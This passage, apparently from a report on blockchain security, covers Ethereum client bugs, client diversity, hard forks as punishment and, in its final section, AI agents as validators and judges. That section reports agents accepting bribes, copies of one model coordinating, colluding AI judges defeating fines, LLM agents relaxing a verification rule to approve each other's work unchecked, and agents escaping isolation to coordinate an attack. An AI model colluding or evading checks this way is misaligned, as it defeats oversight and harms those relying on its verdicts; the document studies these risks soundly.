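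The Holesky testnet had about 1.8 million validators before the upgrade, according to *ACDC #152 summary*. In *Holesky path forward*, ethPandaOps put the number slashed or exited at about one million and expected the exit queue to last until June 2026. Developers therefore opened a replacement network, Hoodi (Beiko, 2025, *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*). A participant in the call that Galaxy summarized objected that stakers on the main network would never accept a mass slashing, and that users would consider Ethereum dead after three weeks without finality.

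### Faults on the main network

Client faults on Ethereum's main network have been much milder. The table combines figures from Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* and Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*.

| Faulty client | Validators absent at worst | Finality | Recovery | Cost to validators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prysm and Teku, 11 and 12 May 2023 | 60%, then 69% | Delayed by 4 epochs, then 9 | Unaided, within about an hour each time | About 28 ether in leak penalties and 55 in missed income |
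| Nethermind, January 2024 | 8% | Continued | Fix within four hours | Ordinary charges for absence |
| Prysm, 4 December 2025 | 25% | Continued | About four and a half hours | About 382 ether in missed rewards |

The two Prysm faults had similar causes. In 2023, malfunctioning nodes broadcast votes for old blocks. Rebuilding an earlier state of the chain to check each vote overwhelmed Prysm, while Lighthouse dropped the votes and kept running. In December 2025, a change to Prysm's code caused the same kind of overload. Some nodes tried to process votes for one checkpoint more than 700 times at once, and proposers missed 248 of 1,344 blocks. Users fixed the problem by changing one setting and restarting.

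Finality survived the second fault because the absent validators held only a quarter of the stake. If validators with another 9% of the stake had also failed, finality would have stopped. The Nethermind fault, which kept the client from processing blocks, was even less dangerous. But Geth served 84% of validators at the time, so a comparable fault in Geth would have stopped finality immediately.

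Client faults reported in 2026 did little damage. In April, a corrupted Geth database stopped one group of Lido validators. The operator's *[Post-Mortem] Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* (2026) put the missed rewards at less than one ether. The failure was independent and did not affect other Geth users.

Developers fixed several more widespread weaknesses before they caused an outage. Faridi (2026) reported in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* that Besu's developers released a fix in July for bugs that could have made nodes unstable. In November, developers patched a consensus client that could have rejected valid signatures and split from the network at the Glamsterdam upgrade, according to CoinTurk's *Ethereum istemcisinde Gloas çatalını etkileyen açık için yama yayımlandı*.

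### Which clients validators run now

Lighthouse is probably the most common consensus client, but estimates of its share of the stake are poor.

| Measurement | Largest consensus client |
|---|---|
| Ethernodes, nodes, June 2026 | Lighthouse, 55% |
| Miga Labs, nodes, September 2026 | Lighthouse, 51% |
| Rated, undisclosed method, September 2026 | Teku, 54% |
| Flashbots relay, proposers, December 2025 | Lighthouse alone, 45% |

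The first row comes from Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*. Adrian's *Ethereum Client-Diversität* compares the two September figures with a third, which put Teku at 99.8% but relied on a classifier that no longer works. Node counts can also be misleading, because a person with one validator and a company with thousands may each run one node.

The Flashbots figure is closer to a share of stake because the protocol chooses proposers by stake, but it covers only proposers who use one relay. Data Always (2025) found in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* that Lighthouse was involved in up to 69% of slots, counting setups that combine several clients. Some of those setups would check Lighthouse against other clients, so the figure doesn't show that Lighthouse could finalize an invalid chain alone.

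Execution clients are more evenly divided. According to Ethernodes, about 40% of nodes run Geth, 27% Nethermind, 15% Reth and 12% Besu. In *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, dataalways examined 377 blocks that proposers built themselves during the Prysm outage and found that 46% came from Geth, 31% from Nethermind, 17% from Besu and 4% from Reth.

### Comparison with collusion

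A bug in shared software can have the same immediate effect as collusion. If 67 of 100 validators run the same faulty program, they can finalize an invalid branch just as a cartel of 67 could, although they have not agreed to anything and usually lose money. Shared software therefore counts against the premise that validators are too independent to act together, even if they have never communicated.

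An attacker can also exploit this dependence without paying any validators. A briber has to persuade 67 people and prove that it will pay, but someone who finds a suitable bug only has to trigger it. Finding bugs may be getting easier. BTC-ECHO's *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk* reported in 2026 that the Ethereum Foundation had used AI agents to find a flaw in gossipsub, a messaging protocol, that would have let an attacker crash validators remotely. According to a developer, finding bugs took surprisingly little work compared with checking which ones were real.

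Once operators on Holesky noticed the fault, they shut down their own validators and worked to restore the valid branch, whereas a cartel would have continued. Such cooperation makes accidental failures easier to repair than deliberate ones, unless the votes already cast prevent validators from returning.

A fine can only influence a validator's choice of which client to run, because it cannot deter a later failure caused by a bug the validator does not know about.

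### Should shared faults cost more?

Ethereum's correlation penalty and inactivity leak both make simultaneous failures more expensive than isolated ones. Feist argues that this encourages operators to choose less popular clients. Ethereum cannot simply reward them for doing so, because an operator could lie about which client it runs. The penalties don't depend on what operators report, because a bug makes everyone who runs the faulty client fail at the same time.

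FXStreet (2024) reported an estimate that a validator could lose 90% of its stake in 40 days if a fault in the majority client stopped finality, but only 0.4% if a fault in a minority client left finality intact.

One objection is that these fines fall on operators who followed the rules and could not have found the bug. Operators also cannot easily avoid the dominant client when measurements disagree about which one it is. The largest fines may be the least credible, because operators, like the depositors of a dominant staking provider, may expect a hard fork to rescue them.

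Slashing validators for voting for an invalid block would be quicker than waiting for the leak, but Feist opposes it for two reasons. First, there is no short proof of the offence, because checking a block can require gigabytes of chain state data. Second, any client might mistake an invalid block for a valid one, whereas validator software can prevent double voting with a few lines of code. Slashing for invalid blocks would therefore expose users of minority clients to serious losses too.

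It is unclear how much the existing fines have changed operators' choices. In early 2022, Prysm probably had over two thirds of the stake. *Finalized no. 33* (Ryan, 2022), an Ethereum Foundation update, reported no progress and urged operators to "Be selfish, run a minority client!" Prysm's share had fallen to about a third by May 2023, and Geth's share has fallen from 84% in January 2024 to less than half. Fear of fines, public pressure and better rival software may all have contributed.

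### Why operators stay with the popular client

A developer at Nethermind told DL News that even a 1% to 3% difference in performance could be worth a lot of money to a large staker, although competing clients had by then caught up with Geth.

Suppose a popular client earns its users 2% more than rival clients do. An operator staking 32 ether earns about 0.84 ether a year, so the advantage is worth about 0.017 ether a year. If the client has 70% of all stake, finalizing an invalid chain would cost the operator about 25 ether, so switching pays if the operator expects this to happen more than once in 1,500 years. If the client has 55%, an invalid block would cost the operator less than 0.32 ether, or 1% of their stake, so they gain by staying unless such a fault happens more than once in about 19 years. Fines therefore give operators little reason to leave a client until its share is close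 to the level at which it could finalize an invalid chain.

Switching software is also risky, because an operator who fails to transfer the record of past votes correctly may double vote and be slashed. Feist suggests keeping the part that signs votes and replacing only the part that follows the chain, which cannot produce a slashable vote by itself. But the operator still has to do the work, while most of the benefit goes to other Ethereum users.

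Large operators can run several clients at once. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* cites one Lido operator that uses five execution clients and six consensus clients. *Fusaka Fork Downtime* describes another operator whose Nethermind nodes failed after the Fusaka upgrade in December 2025. The operator moved the affected validators to its spare client, Geth, and had almost fully recovered after 52 minutes.

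Some validator software votes only if a set number of clients agree. On Holesky, a validator connected to all five execution clients would have voted for the invalid branch if it required three to agree, because three had the same fault. If it required four, it would have abstained. A stricter rule prevents some invalid votes but makes validators abstain more often, and finality stops if validators holding more than a third of the stake abstain.

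## Hard forks and social consensus as the last resort

If a cartel of validators controls enough stake to keep evidence against its members off the ledger, only people outside the protocol can punish it. Chung and Liu-Zhang call such punishment social slashing, as opposed to algorithmic slashing, which nodes carry out when there is proof of an offence.

Users can get around bribed or colluding validators with a hard fork, a rule change that makes a new chain incompatible with the old software. The attackers cannot veto the fork, but nobody has the authority to order it. It works only with social consensus, which means that users, exchanges and developers agree on which chain and rules they accept.

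### Removing a cartel from Ethereum

Suppose 67 of 100 equal validators refuse to build on any block that contains Dana's payments. Users could remove the cartel in five steps:

1. Researchers and node operators compare records and agree that an attack is under way.
2. The teams that write Ethereum's clients agree on the last block to keep.
3. They release software that rejects the cartel's later blocks. The 33 honest validators install it and start a branch that includes Dana's payments.
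4. The new software also deletes the cartel's stake.
5. Exchanges, applications and users decide which chain's coins they will accept.

The fourth step leaves the honest validators with all the remaining stake, so they can finalize blocks immediately. Otherwise, they would have to wait about a month for the inactivity leak to reduce the cartel's stake from 67 units to 16.5.

The first step is easy if the cartel has finalized two conflicting blocks, because anyone can check the signatures. Censorship is harder to prove, and Dana's case becomes convincing only after the same validators have ignored many of her payments.

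In the fifth step, some companies have much more influence than others. The cartel's chain keeps running, so every coin and token exists on both chains. Suppose a company has issued $1 billion of tokens and holds $1 billion in a bank to redeem them. After the split there are $2 billion of tokens but only $1 billion in the bank. The company has to choose which tokens to honour, and the others become worthless, along with any loans they secured.

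### Why miners are harder to single out

Bitcoin's users can also reject an attacker's branch manually. This would restore Alice's payment for the car, but the cartel that cheated her would keep its machines and could attack again. To disable those machines, users would have to change the hash function, which would disable everyone else's too. If the cartel owned $15 billion of machines and honest miners owned $10 billion, the change would destroy all $25 billion. On a proof-of-stake chain with the same split, a fork could delete the cartel's $15 billion of coins and leave honest validators' $10 billion alone.

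Changing the hash function also works only once. In a 2020 essay on the advantages of proof of stake, Buterin pointed out that mining would then move to general-purpose hardware, which an attacker can rent and which no further change would disable. He compared the attacks that could follow to "spawn camping", in which a video game player kills an opponent each time the opponent reappears. Under proof of stake, by contrast, an attacker has to buy new coins after every fork.

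Neither kind of fork punishes a briber who owns no machines or coins. Both punish the people who took the bribe, and deter the briber only by leading those people to demand larger bribes.

### The DAO

Ethereum's most famous fork overrode a contract and left the miners in place. In 2016 investors put about $150 million of ether into The DAO, a smart contract that worked as an investment fund. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a copy of the contract. The contract's rules locked the ether there for several weeks, which gave people time to respond.

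Developers first suggested that miners refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. Researchers then noticed that a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it did. An attacker could send transactions that performed long calculations and interacted with The DAO only at the end, and miners would have to discard them without collecting a fee. Developers abandoned the plan because it would have let an attacker waste miners' computing power for free.

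The hard fork followed on 20 July. It moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money, without changing anyone else's transactions. In a vote beforehand, holders of 87% of the participating ether supported the fork, but only 5.5% of all ether was used to vote, and a quarter of the votes in favour came from one address. The vote was therefore weak evidence of what users wanted. The later move of most miners, exchanges and applications to the new chain was better evidence.

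A minority stayed on the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic, and the exchange Poloniex began trading its coins four days later. The attacker kept the stolen coins on that chain. The fork took away the more valuable copy of them, but the other copy still had value as long as some people wanted it.

The fork also did not establish a general right to have losses reversed. In November 2017 someone accidentally disabled a contract that many wallets built by the company Parity relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Parity's supporters proposed a fork to recover the money, but 55% of the vote, weighted by ether holdings, opposed it in April 2018, and the proposal went no further.

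### Steem and Hive

On Steem, a blockchain for social media, a fork let users escape a captured set of block producers. Coin holders elected 20 main producers, called witnesses. Each staked coin counted in full for up to 30 candidates, so a group with 51% of the voting coins could fill all 20 places.

In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the main website. The company owned about a fifth of all STEEM coins, which earlier managers had promised to use to develop the network, not to vote. The witnesses feared that Sun would break this promise, so they changed their software to freeze the company's coins. This censored an owner who had not yet broken any protocol rule.

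On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked their customers' coins and voted with them. The exchanges and Steemit's allies replaced all 20 main witnesses and unfroze the company's coins. Staked coins took 13 weeks to withdraw in full, so the exchanges had tied up funds their customers might ask for. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests, and Binance's chief executive said he had believed he was approving a routine upgrade.

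The displaced witnesses and many users launched a new chain, Hive, on 20 March, 18 days after the takeover. It copied the balances of ordinary Steem users but gave no spendable coins to Steemit or to accounts that had supported the takeover. Developers moved to Hive, several exchanges listed it, and Hive's users no longer had to outvote Steemit to elect witnesses.

Users who left for Hive still held coins on Steem. On 20 May, Steem's new witnesses carried out their own hard fork and took about 23.6 million STEEM, worth some $5 million, from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had backed Hive. Each side had now used a hard fork against the other. A fork can remove coins from anyone its supporters choose, without proof that the owner did anything wrong.

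### Two pools rebuild Ravencoin

Ravencoin, a currency based on Bitcoin's code, shows how quickly a fork can happen when few people need to agree. In August 2026, attackers used a software flaw to mine invalid blocks that other nodes accepted. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Ravencoin rolls back blockchain after exploit* reported that developers fixed the flaw after the chain had accumulated about four days of invalid history. Two mining pools that controlled most of the hashpower began to rebuild the chain from a block before the exploit.

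Nodes with the corrected software could reject the invalid blocks no matter how much work their branch contained. Older nodes would switch only when the rebuilt branch contained more work. If the pools mined the rebuilt branch with 80% of the hashpower and everyone else stayed on the old one, catching up on four days of work would take almost a week.

Rebuilding also reverses honest payments. Suppose Hana deposited Ravencoin at an exchange on the second day, sold it and withdrew dollars. On the rebuilt branch she has her coins back, and the exchange takes the loss, just as if she had double-spent them. Several exchanges therefore stopped deposits and withdrawals. Web3 Is Going Just Great described the rollback as under way, so its account doesn't show whether every exchange accepted the rebuilt branch or who paid for losses like this one.

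Ravencoin had made the opposite choice in 2020, when an attacker exploited a flaw to create extra coins and sold them on an exchange. By the time developers understood the flaw, these coins had mixed with genuine ones, and destroying them would have hurt innocent buyers. The developers left them in circulation, so all holders shared the loss through inflation.

Ravencoin's ordinary procedure for changing its rules was much slower than the two pools. The release notes for version 4.7.0 describe a patch for a different flaw, which let someone with one unit of an asset create an enormous number of copies. The patch needed adoption by 70% of miners to take effect, and had not reached that level when a newer version became necessary. The pools' control of the hashpower made a quick repair possible, but it would also have let them rebuild the chain for their own benefit.

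In March 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in a Litecoin privacy feature to turn about 1.2 litecoins into a claim on 85,034, according to Particle.news' *Litecoin Details MWEB Flaw That Forged 85,034 LTC*. Developers worked with mining pools to freeze the proceeds. A second attempt in April produced 13 invalid blocks, which the network dropped because miners with updated software had kept working on the valid branch.

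### Sui's validators freeze stolen money

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest decentralized exchange on the proof-of-stake blockchain Sui. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but validators froze the other $162 million by ignoring every transaction from the attacker's two addresses. Sui needs signatures from validators with more than two thirds of the stake to process a transaction, so validators with a third of it can freeze an account.

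The freeze was censorship, because the attacker's transactions carried valid signatures and paid their fees. It was also joint action outside the protocol's normal rules, although no outsider had to bribe anyone. Nobody could sign for the attacker, so to return the money, validators voted on an upgrade that would let a specified address move the frozen coins. Validators with 90.9% of the stake approved it within a week of the theft. The money went to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm controlled jointly.

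Many users welcomed the result, and Cetus customers recovered money they would otherwise have lost. Critics objected that the validators had shown they could freeze and transfer anyone's coins. Both points are right. A rule strong enough to stop validators from freezing an innocent person's account would also have protected the thief's.

### Does security come from the users?

Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, argue that Bitcoin's users help protect it from majority attacks in a way that payments to miners do not. They measure a ledger's security by the least an attacker must spend to make honest nodes disagree about a payment they have accepted. Budish had concluded that block rewards must grow with the amount at risk, but Leshno and colleagues find that higher rewards do not fix the problem at all if miners are small and care only about profit.

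Bitcoin's software cannot distinguish a branch mined in secret from one mined honestly, so it pays the attackers when it should fine them. If the currency's price falls after an attack, every miner loses money, including those who refused to take part.

Since nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin in this way, Leshno, Pass and Shi infer that something else deters attackers, and they point to the likelihood that users would restore the correct ledger through a hard fork. An attacker who spends $5 million on hashpower and then sees users reverse the result has wasted the money. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a shortage of rentable hashpower and the value of mining machines could also explain the lack of attacks. *Can open decentralized ledgers be economically secure?*, an earlier draft, acknowledges that such a fork takes significant coordination and effort.

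Users must also recognize the attack. In August 2020, someone replaced 3,693 Ethereum Classic blocks in the first of three attacks that month, but users did not at first realize it was an attack. FXStreet's *Ethereum Classic Market Update* (2020) reported that developers thought a miner might have lost its internet connection for 12 hours. The developers told holders not to worry and advised miners to continue on the new branch because it had the most work behind it.

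Leshno and colleagues try to build the users' response into the software. In their protocol, Stubborn Nakamoto, each node waits before treating a payment as final and never reverses it afterwards. Suppose messages take at most ten minutes to reach everyone, and Alice's node has seen enough blocks on top of the payment for her car. Her node then waits another twenty minutes, which is long enough for those blocks to reach every other node and for any node that already knows of a conflicting branch to reply. If no conflict appears, Alice can release the car, and her node will ignore any secret branch that appears later, however long it is.

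This protects Alice against an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as messages keep arriving in time. But nodes stop adding transactions when they see a conflict that they cannot safely resolve. An attacker can no longer steal from Alice but can still halt the ledger, which would benefit someone who had bet against the currency. Leshno and colleagues prove that the protocol then needs outside help to restart. They model this help as a "recovery oracle", a source that gives every node the branch to continue. In practice the community would play this role. Their measure of security also covers only conflicting histories, so the protocol does not protect Dana if miners leave out her payments.

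### Disputes that a fork should not settle

If users can overrule validators, applications may also want to rely on users to do so. Suppose Ethereum's validators also voted on the price of ether in dollars, and a lending contract used the result. If a majority lied, users could in principle fork the chain and delete the liars' stake, so the contract would have the protection of the whole network.

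In a 2023 essay, *Don't Overload Ethereum's Consensus*, Buterin objected to applications that expect the community to fork Ethereum when something goes wrong with them. He saw little harm in validators using their stake to secure other services, provided that any losses stayed with those who took part. Users can usually agree that two finalized blocks conflict, but they may not agree on an exchange rate during a currency crisis or on which of two rival governments is legitimate. A chain that had to decide such questions could split along national lines. Each such fork would also encourage other applications to expect one.

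EigenLayer, a service that lets people use staked ether as security for other applications, proposed a narrower remedy in 2024. Its token, EIGEN, can fork without a fork of Ethereum. The design is meant for what EigenLayer calls intersubjective faults, which any reasonable observer would recognize but a contract could not prove. For example, if operators report that a bitcoin costs $1, everyone knows they are lying, but a contract can't prove it from their signatures.

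To punish the liars, a challenger puts up a bond and creates a new version of the token that leaves out the liars' holdings. Everyone else can claim as many new tokens as they had old ones. Users, exchanges and applications then decide which version to value. If they choose the new one, the liars are left with tokens that nobody wants. If they ignore it, the challenger loses the bond.

A fork would cause trouble for a lending contract that held the old tokens and could not choose between versions. EigenLayer therefore uses two linked tokens. One is for staking and can fork. The other is a wrapper that people can trade or lend without following every dispute, and can later exchange for the version they prefer.

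The remedy still depends on people paying attention at the right time. It is hard to establish later whether an operator refused to supply data for an hour, whereas anyone can look up last month's bitcoin price. Honest holders also have a financial interest in the verdict. If the accused own 60 million of the 100 million tokens and the total value stays at $100 million, deleting their share raises the price of each remaining token from $1 to $2.50. The fork can take only EIGEN, so it cannot deter a lie that earns more than the liars' tokens are worth.

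### Forks as punishment

A validator deciding whether to join a cartel has to estimate how likely a fork is. Slashing follows a published formula, but a fork depends on community politics. The DAO and Parity cases show that similar requests for a fork can get different answers.

Forking also harms the people who do it. If a split would cost Ethereum's users $50 million in halted trading and emergency work, they have little reason to fork over a $1 million theft, so an attacker who keeps to small thefts may never provoke a fork. Users might still fork at a loss to deter later attackers, just as an exchange might pay for a counterattack to protect its reputation. But someone has to investigate the attack, write the software and persuade the others, and those people bear most of the burden. This free-rider problem is worst at the start. Once a fork has enough support, each user gains by following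 it, because coins on the abandoned chain lose their value.

The slowness of a hard fork matters less against some attackers than others. The DAO's investors waited 33 days for theirs. A fork that took as long would still catch a large coalition in Ethereum's exit queue, since two thirds of the stake would need months to leave, but it would be too late to recover goods or dollars from a double-spender.

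Deleting stake can also punish the wrong people. If the companies that run Lido's validators joined a cartel, a fork that removed their stake would take ether from depositors who had no part in it. Sparing the depositors would leave those companies with much less to lose. Developers would have to decide which accounts to penalize while depositors lobbied to be excluded.

Users who want a fork may also be unable to persuade others to join them. In 2026 a group of Bitcoin users promoted BIP-110, a rule change to limit non-payment data in blocks, but they failed to persuade the rest. Lopp, a critic who had predicted the failure six months earlier, reviews the campaign in *BIP-110 Post Mortem*. Widespread reluctance to change the rules protects Bitcoin from a determined faction, but it would also slow a fork against a cartel.

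A cartel of validators can also try to control which chain people adopt after a fork. If it wins over the largest exchanges and the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens, it does not have to persuade millions of users. Suppose a government orders the cartel on Ethereum to censor Dana. The same government can order a token issuer to redeem tokens only on the cartel's chain. Users who prefer the chain that includes Dana's payments could not then redeem their tokens for dollars there.

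## When the enforcers are AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out. Agents could run validators on a chain such as Ethereum under its existing rules and fines. They could also judge one another's work on a network that pays for good work and fines bad work. The claims below about AI-run validators are mostly inferred from how blockchains operate. Researchers have tested agents that check each other's work, but only in small groups and for points instead of money.

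### Agents that run validators

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect bribe-taking to be automated, though they did not test this. The standard interface they propose for bribery contracts would make automation easier, because one program could read the offer in any contract that uses it, compare the offer with the validator's minimum price and submit a signature to collect the money. The program would not need AI to make that comparison.

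AI could still increase the number of validators that respond to bribes. Suppose each bribe pays two cents, and a validator's owner would need an hour, which she values at $40, to install and check the software. She would have to collect 2,000 bribes to recover that cost. If an agent that already runs her validator can do the job for 20 cents of computing, she needs only ten. Small owners now have little reason to bother with tiny bribes, but agents might make them as easy to bribe as large owners.

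Agents could also organize faster than people. Ethereum announces validators' duties at least 6.4 minutes in advance, which gives software much more room to negotiate than it gives people. Speed would help most with brief attacks, such as removing a recent block. It would not shorten the exit queue, so a coalition that needed months to withdraw its stake would still risk losing it in a hard fork. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during cybersecurity evaluations coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face.

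An owner can limit what her agent can sell. If separate, ordinary software holds the signing key and refuses to sign contradictory votes, the agent cannot commit a slashable offence. It could still sell a vote for the wrong block, because the software would sign any vote that doesn't contradict an earlier one. To prevent that, the signing software would have to work out the correct vote itself, as validator software does today.

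### Many copies of one model

Validators that run the same client can fail together, and agents built on the same language model may make the same choices. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites a finding that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they cannot communicate.

Many bribery schemes have two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what validators expect each other to do. If ten validators consult the same model with the same information, they will probably all refuse the bribe or all accept it.

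Similar reasoning could make small validators harder to bribe. In the earlier example of 10,000 equal validators, one that does not expect to change the outcome might accept $50, although a successful attack would cost it $1,000. But if one model runs 6,000 of the validators, and each copy expects the others to answer as it does, a copy that accepts should expect all 6,000 to accept. It should therefore compare the $50 with the $1,000 its owner would lose. The similarity could also help a briber, because a message that persuaded one copy would probably persuade them all. Both effects are inferences and depend on how closely the copies' decisions match in practice.

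### Work that leaves no proof

Two conflicting signatures prove that a validator double voted, but poor work rarely leaves such evidence. Suppose Hana pays an agent to summarize a long contract, and the summary omits an expensive penalty clause. The agent's signature proves that it sent the summary, but somebody has to read the contract to discover the omission.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain-based economy in which agents write the rules for each job as smart contracts, ordinary software carries them out, and people settle disputes. Every agent has a human owner, who pays its fines. A fine can therefore influence the owner's choice of agent even if it has no direct effect on the agent's behaviour. The design uses three kinds of checks, with these assumed rates of detection:

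| What the agent does | Comparing hashes | Several agents repeat the task | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a different output | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Sends misleading content in the right format | About 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
| Manipulates its use of computing resources | About 0% | About 0% | 20–40% |
| Works too slowly | About 0% | 67% | 90% or more |

Ruan and Zhang did not measure these rates and left validation to a later paper. Still, the contrast in the second row is plausible. A hash check can show that a file has not changed, but a misleading file passes if it is the one the agent promised to send.

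Networks that pay for this kind of work therefore return to voting. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes two earlier designs. In BlockAgents, agents debate a proposed answer and a majority must accept it. Trusted MultiLLMN requires votes backed by more than two thirds of the honest stake. *Agoran* (2025), a marketplace design for mobile networks, instead uses one language model to compare agents' messages with known patterns of collusion and abuse. If the model classifies a message as malicious, an automatic fine temporarily reduces the sender's influence.

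Bittensor, a blockchain network whose validators score AI work, also depends on judgment. The network can record each score and pay accordingly, but the record cannot prove that the score was deserved, which undermines the premise that offences leave proof. Recorded scores also help a briber check that a validator scored as agreed, just as recorded votes do on Ethereum.

### What a fine must be worth

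Suppose an agent can gain V by cheating, has locked up a stake s, and loses a fraction f of it if caught. If P is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when

s × f × P > V.

Suppose an agent could steal $100,000 on a job, and f is 33%, as in AgentCity. Three judges examine the work, and two must approve it. Each honest judge has a 50% chance of noticing that the content is misleading.

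Ruan and Zhang count the cheating as detected if honest judges are in the majority and at least one of them notices it. With three independent, honest judges, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the stake must exceed $346,000. But if only one judge notices, the other two will approve the work, which is enough under a two-out-of-three rule. At least two judges must therefore notice, which lowers the chance to 50% and raises the necessary stake to $606,000.

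| Three judges | Detection by the published formula | Stake needed | Detection if two must object | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, with independent errors | 87.5% | $346,000 | 50% | $606,000 |
| All honest, with identical errors | 50% | $606,000 | 50% | $606,000 |
| One colludes, the others err independently | 75% | $404,000 | 25% | $1.2 million |
| Two collude | 0% | No stake is enough | 0% | No stake is enough |

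Once two AI judges collude, the size of the fine doesn't matter because nobody has to pay it. A cartel of validators can also avoid fines by keeping evidence off the ledger, but it needs a large share of the chain's stake to do so, whereas two judges are enough here.

The judges in the second row run the same model and miss the same things. By the published formula, three of them are no better than one. If two judges must object, their similarity does no harm in this example, because they also notice the same problems.

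Ruan and Zhang assume that each judge has an independent 12% chance of being willing to collude. Averaging over the combinations of judges gives a detection rate of 80.5% and a stake of $376,000. Requiring two objections lowers the detection rate to 41% and raises the stake to $738,000. The 12% rests on the assumptions that 90% of agents in an open network would collude and that a registration stake worth about $2.50 deters most of them. Independence is also doubtful. If all three judges ran the same model and the same offer corrupted either all of them or none, the chance of a corrupt majority would rise from 4% to 12%.

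Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the prototype's smallest stake for a job, worth 38 cents, deters only thefts of up to about ten cents. The larger stakes they recommend for real use would be expensive even for honest agents. Locking up $376,000 for a day costs $103 at 10% annual interest, while running the language model costs at most about $1. They accept that this could leave the work to wealthy operators. They suggest that small owners could pool their stakes, as depositors do through Lido, but pooling could concentrate control again.

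Disputes go to a panel, which has seven people by default. On a $100,000 job, each of them stakes $14,286. Ruan and Zhang argue that bribing five of them would be irrational because it would cost 71% of the job's value. But in their formula for the agents' stakes, they assume that an attacker can take the full $100,000, which would leave the attacker with almost $29,000 after paying the bribes. Slashing a panel member takes five votes, so the two members who refused the bribe could not punish the other five.

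AgentCity also looks for collusion by flagging agents that rank proposals in very similar ways. This might flag independent agents that rank proposals similarly because they are built on the same model, and colluders could avoid detection by coordinating only on important votes.

### Fines, informers and new identities

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how five human remedies for collusion might apply to AI agents: sanctions, leniency for informers, auditing, market design and governance. It cites a simulation by Chica and co-authors in which simple pricing programs learned to collude. A large enough penalty for high prices, which anyone could observe, almost eliminated the collusion.

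Sanctions are harder to apply when investigators cannot tell whether agents coordinated or each found the same profitable behaviour independently. An owner can also copy a punished agent, change it slightly and rename it. Idowu and colleagues say it is unresolved when such a copy becomes a different agent. A deposit partly avoids this problem, because the owner loses the money even if the agent is renamed. But bans and damaged reputations have little effect on an owner who can replace an agent for almost nothing.

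Leniency programmes divide a cartel by sparing the first member who confesses. In the European case against truck manufacturers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to robots and other physical agents. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the system rewards informers from the colluders' deposits. An informer also puts down a deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. A smart contract pays the reward without revealing who sent the report.

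Liu and colleagues report that the scheme kept performance close to what it was without collusion, both in simulations and with physical robots. The scheme assumes that agents seek the highest payoff and that an honest manager runs the system. That manager is the kind of central authority that decentralized enforcement was supposed to replace. Colluders can respond by requiring a deposit from each member and keeping it if the member informs, as in Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme for validators.

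Agents may not learn to report unsafe tasks even when reporting would leave them better off. Casheekar and Tangirala model a team that earns a shared reward for each completed task. Any witness to an unsafe task can stop it by reporting, and an auditor fines witnesses that stay silent. Suppose a task earns the team $100 and has four witnesses, each facing an expected fine of $37.50 for silence. If all four stay silent, the team loses $50, and if all four report, it loses nothing. But if only one reports, the team gives up $100 to save $37.50 in fines. Training that improves the team by small steps can therefore leave all four silent.

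If the four witnesses share one policy but act independently, expected fines must total more than $400 before training reliably leads them away from silence. If each has its own policy, slightly more than $100 is enough, because the auditor can concentrate the fines on one witness until it learns to report. Once it does, the task earns nothing, so the others learn to report even if their fines are tiny.

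Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks, not language models. At one level of auditing, teams that shared a single network did not learn to report unsafe tasks reliably while completing safe ones in any of 48 runs. They succeeded in all 48 when a single random draw chose the same action for every agent in the team. Using separate networks for witnesses of the same task reduced unsafe completions by about 34 percentage points compared with random groupings, but only nine of 48 runs met both goals. Agents that always act alike can thus be easier to correct than agents that share a policy but act independently.

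### Collusion without instructions

Experiments by Shi and co-authors show that language-model agents can start approving each other's work without checking it, even though nobody asks them to. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game used. Two agents play ten rounds together and remember the earlier ones. In each round, each agent does a task, such as looking for a bug in code, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after it has received the other's complete work log. But a log usually runs to thousands of characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule always requires rejection.

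The reward, however, favors accepting work without the log. An agent earns ten points if its verdict matches the true quality of the work. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. After several rejections, agents typically write themselves a note that relaxes the rule, then begin to accept. The experimenters call it collusion when both agents accept in the same round.

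Luo and colleagues used the published records to calculate how often ten models colluded. The rates ranged from 14% of rounds for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model at the tasks, was also among those that colluded most, at 82%.

This is weaker evidence of conspiracy than the name suggests. The agents can follow the rule only by rejecting work that is usually good, and many pairs never explicitly agree to break it. The behaviour is closer to the verifier's dilemma, in which a miner skips a check because blocks are nearly always valid. It supports the concern that agents will approve work without checking it, but it does not show that they would accept bribes.

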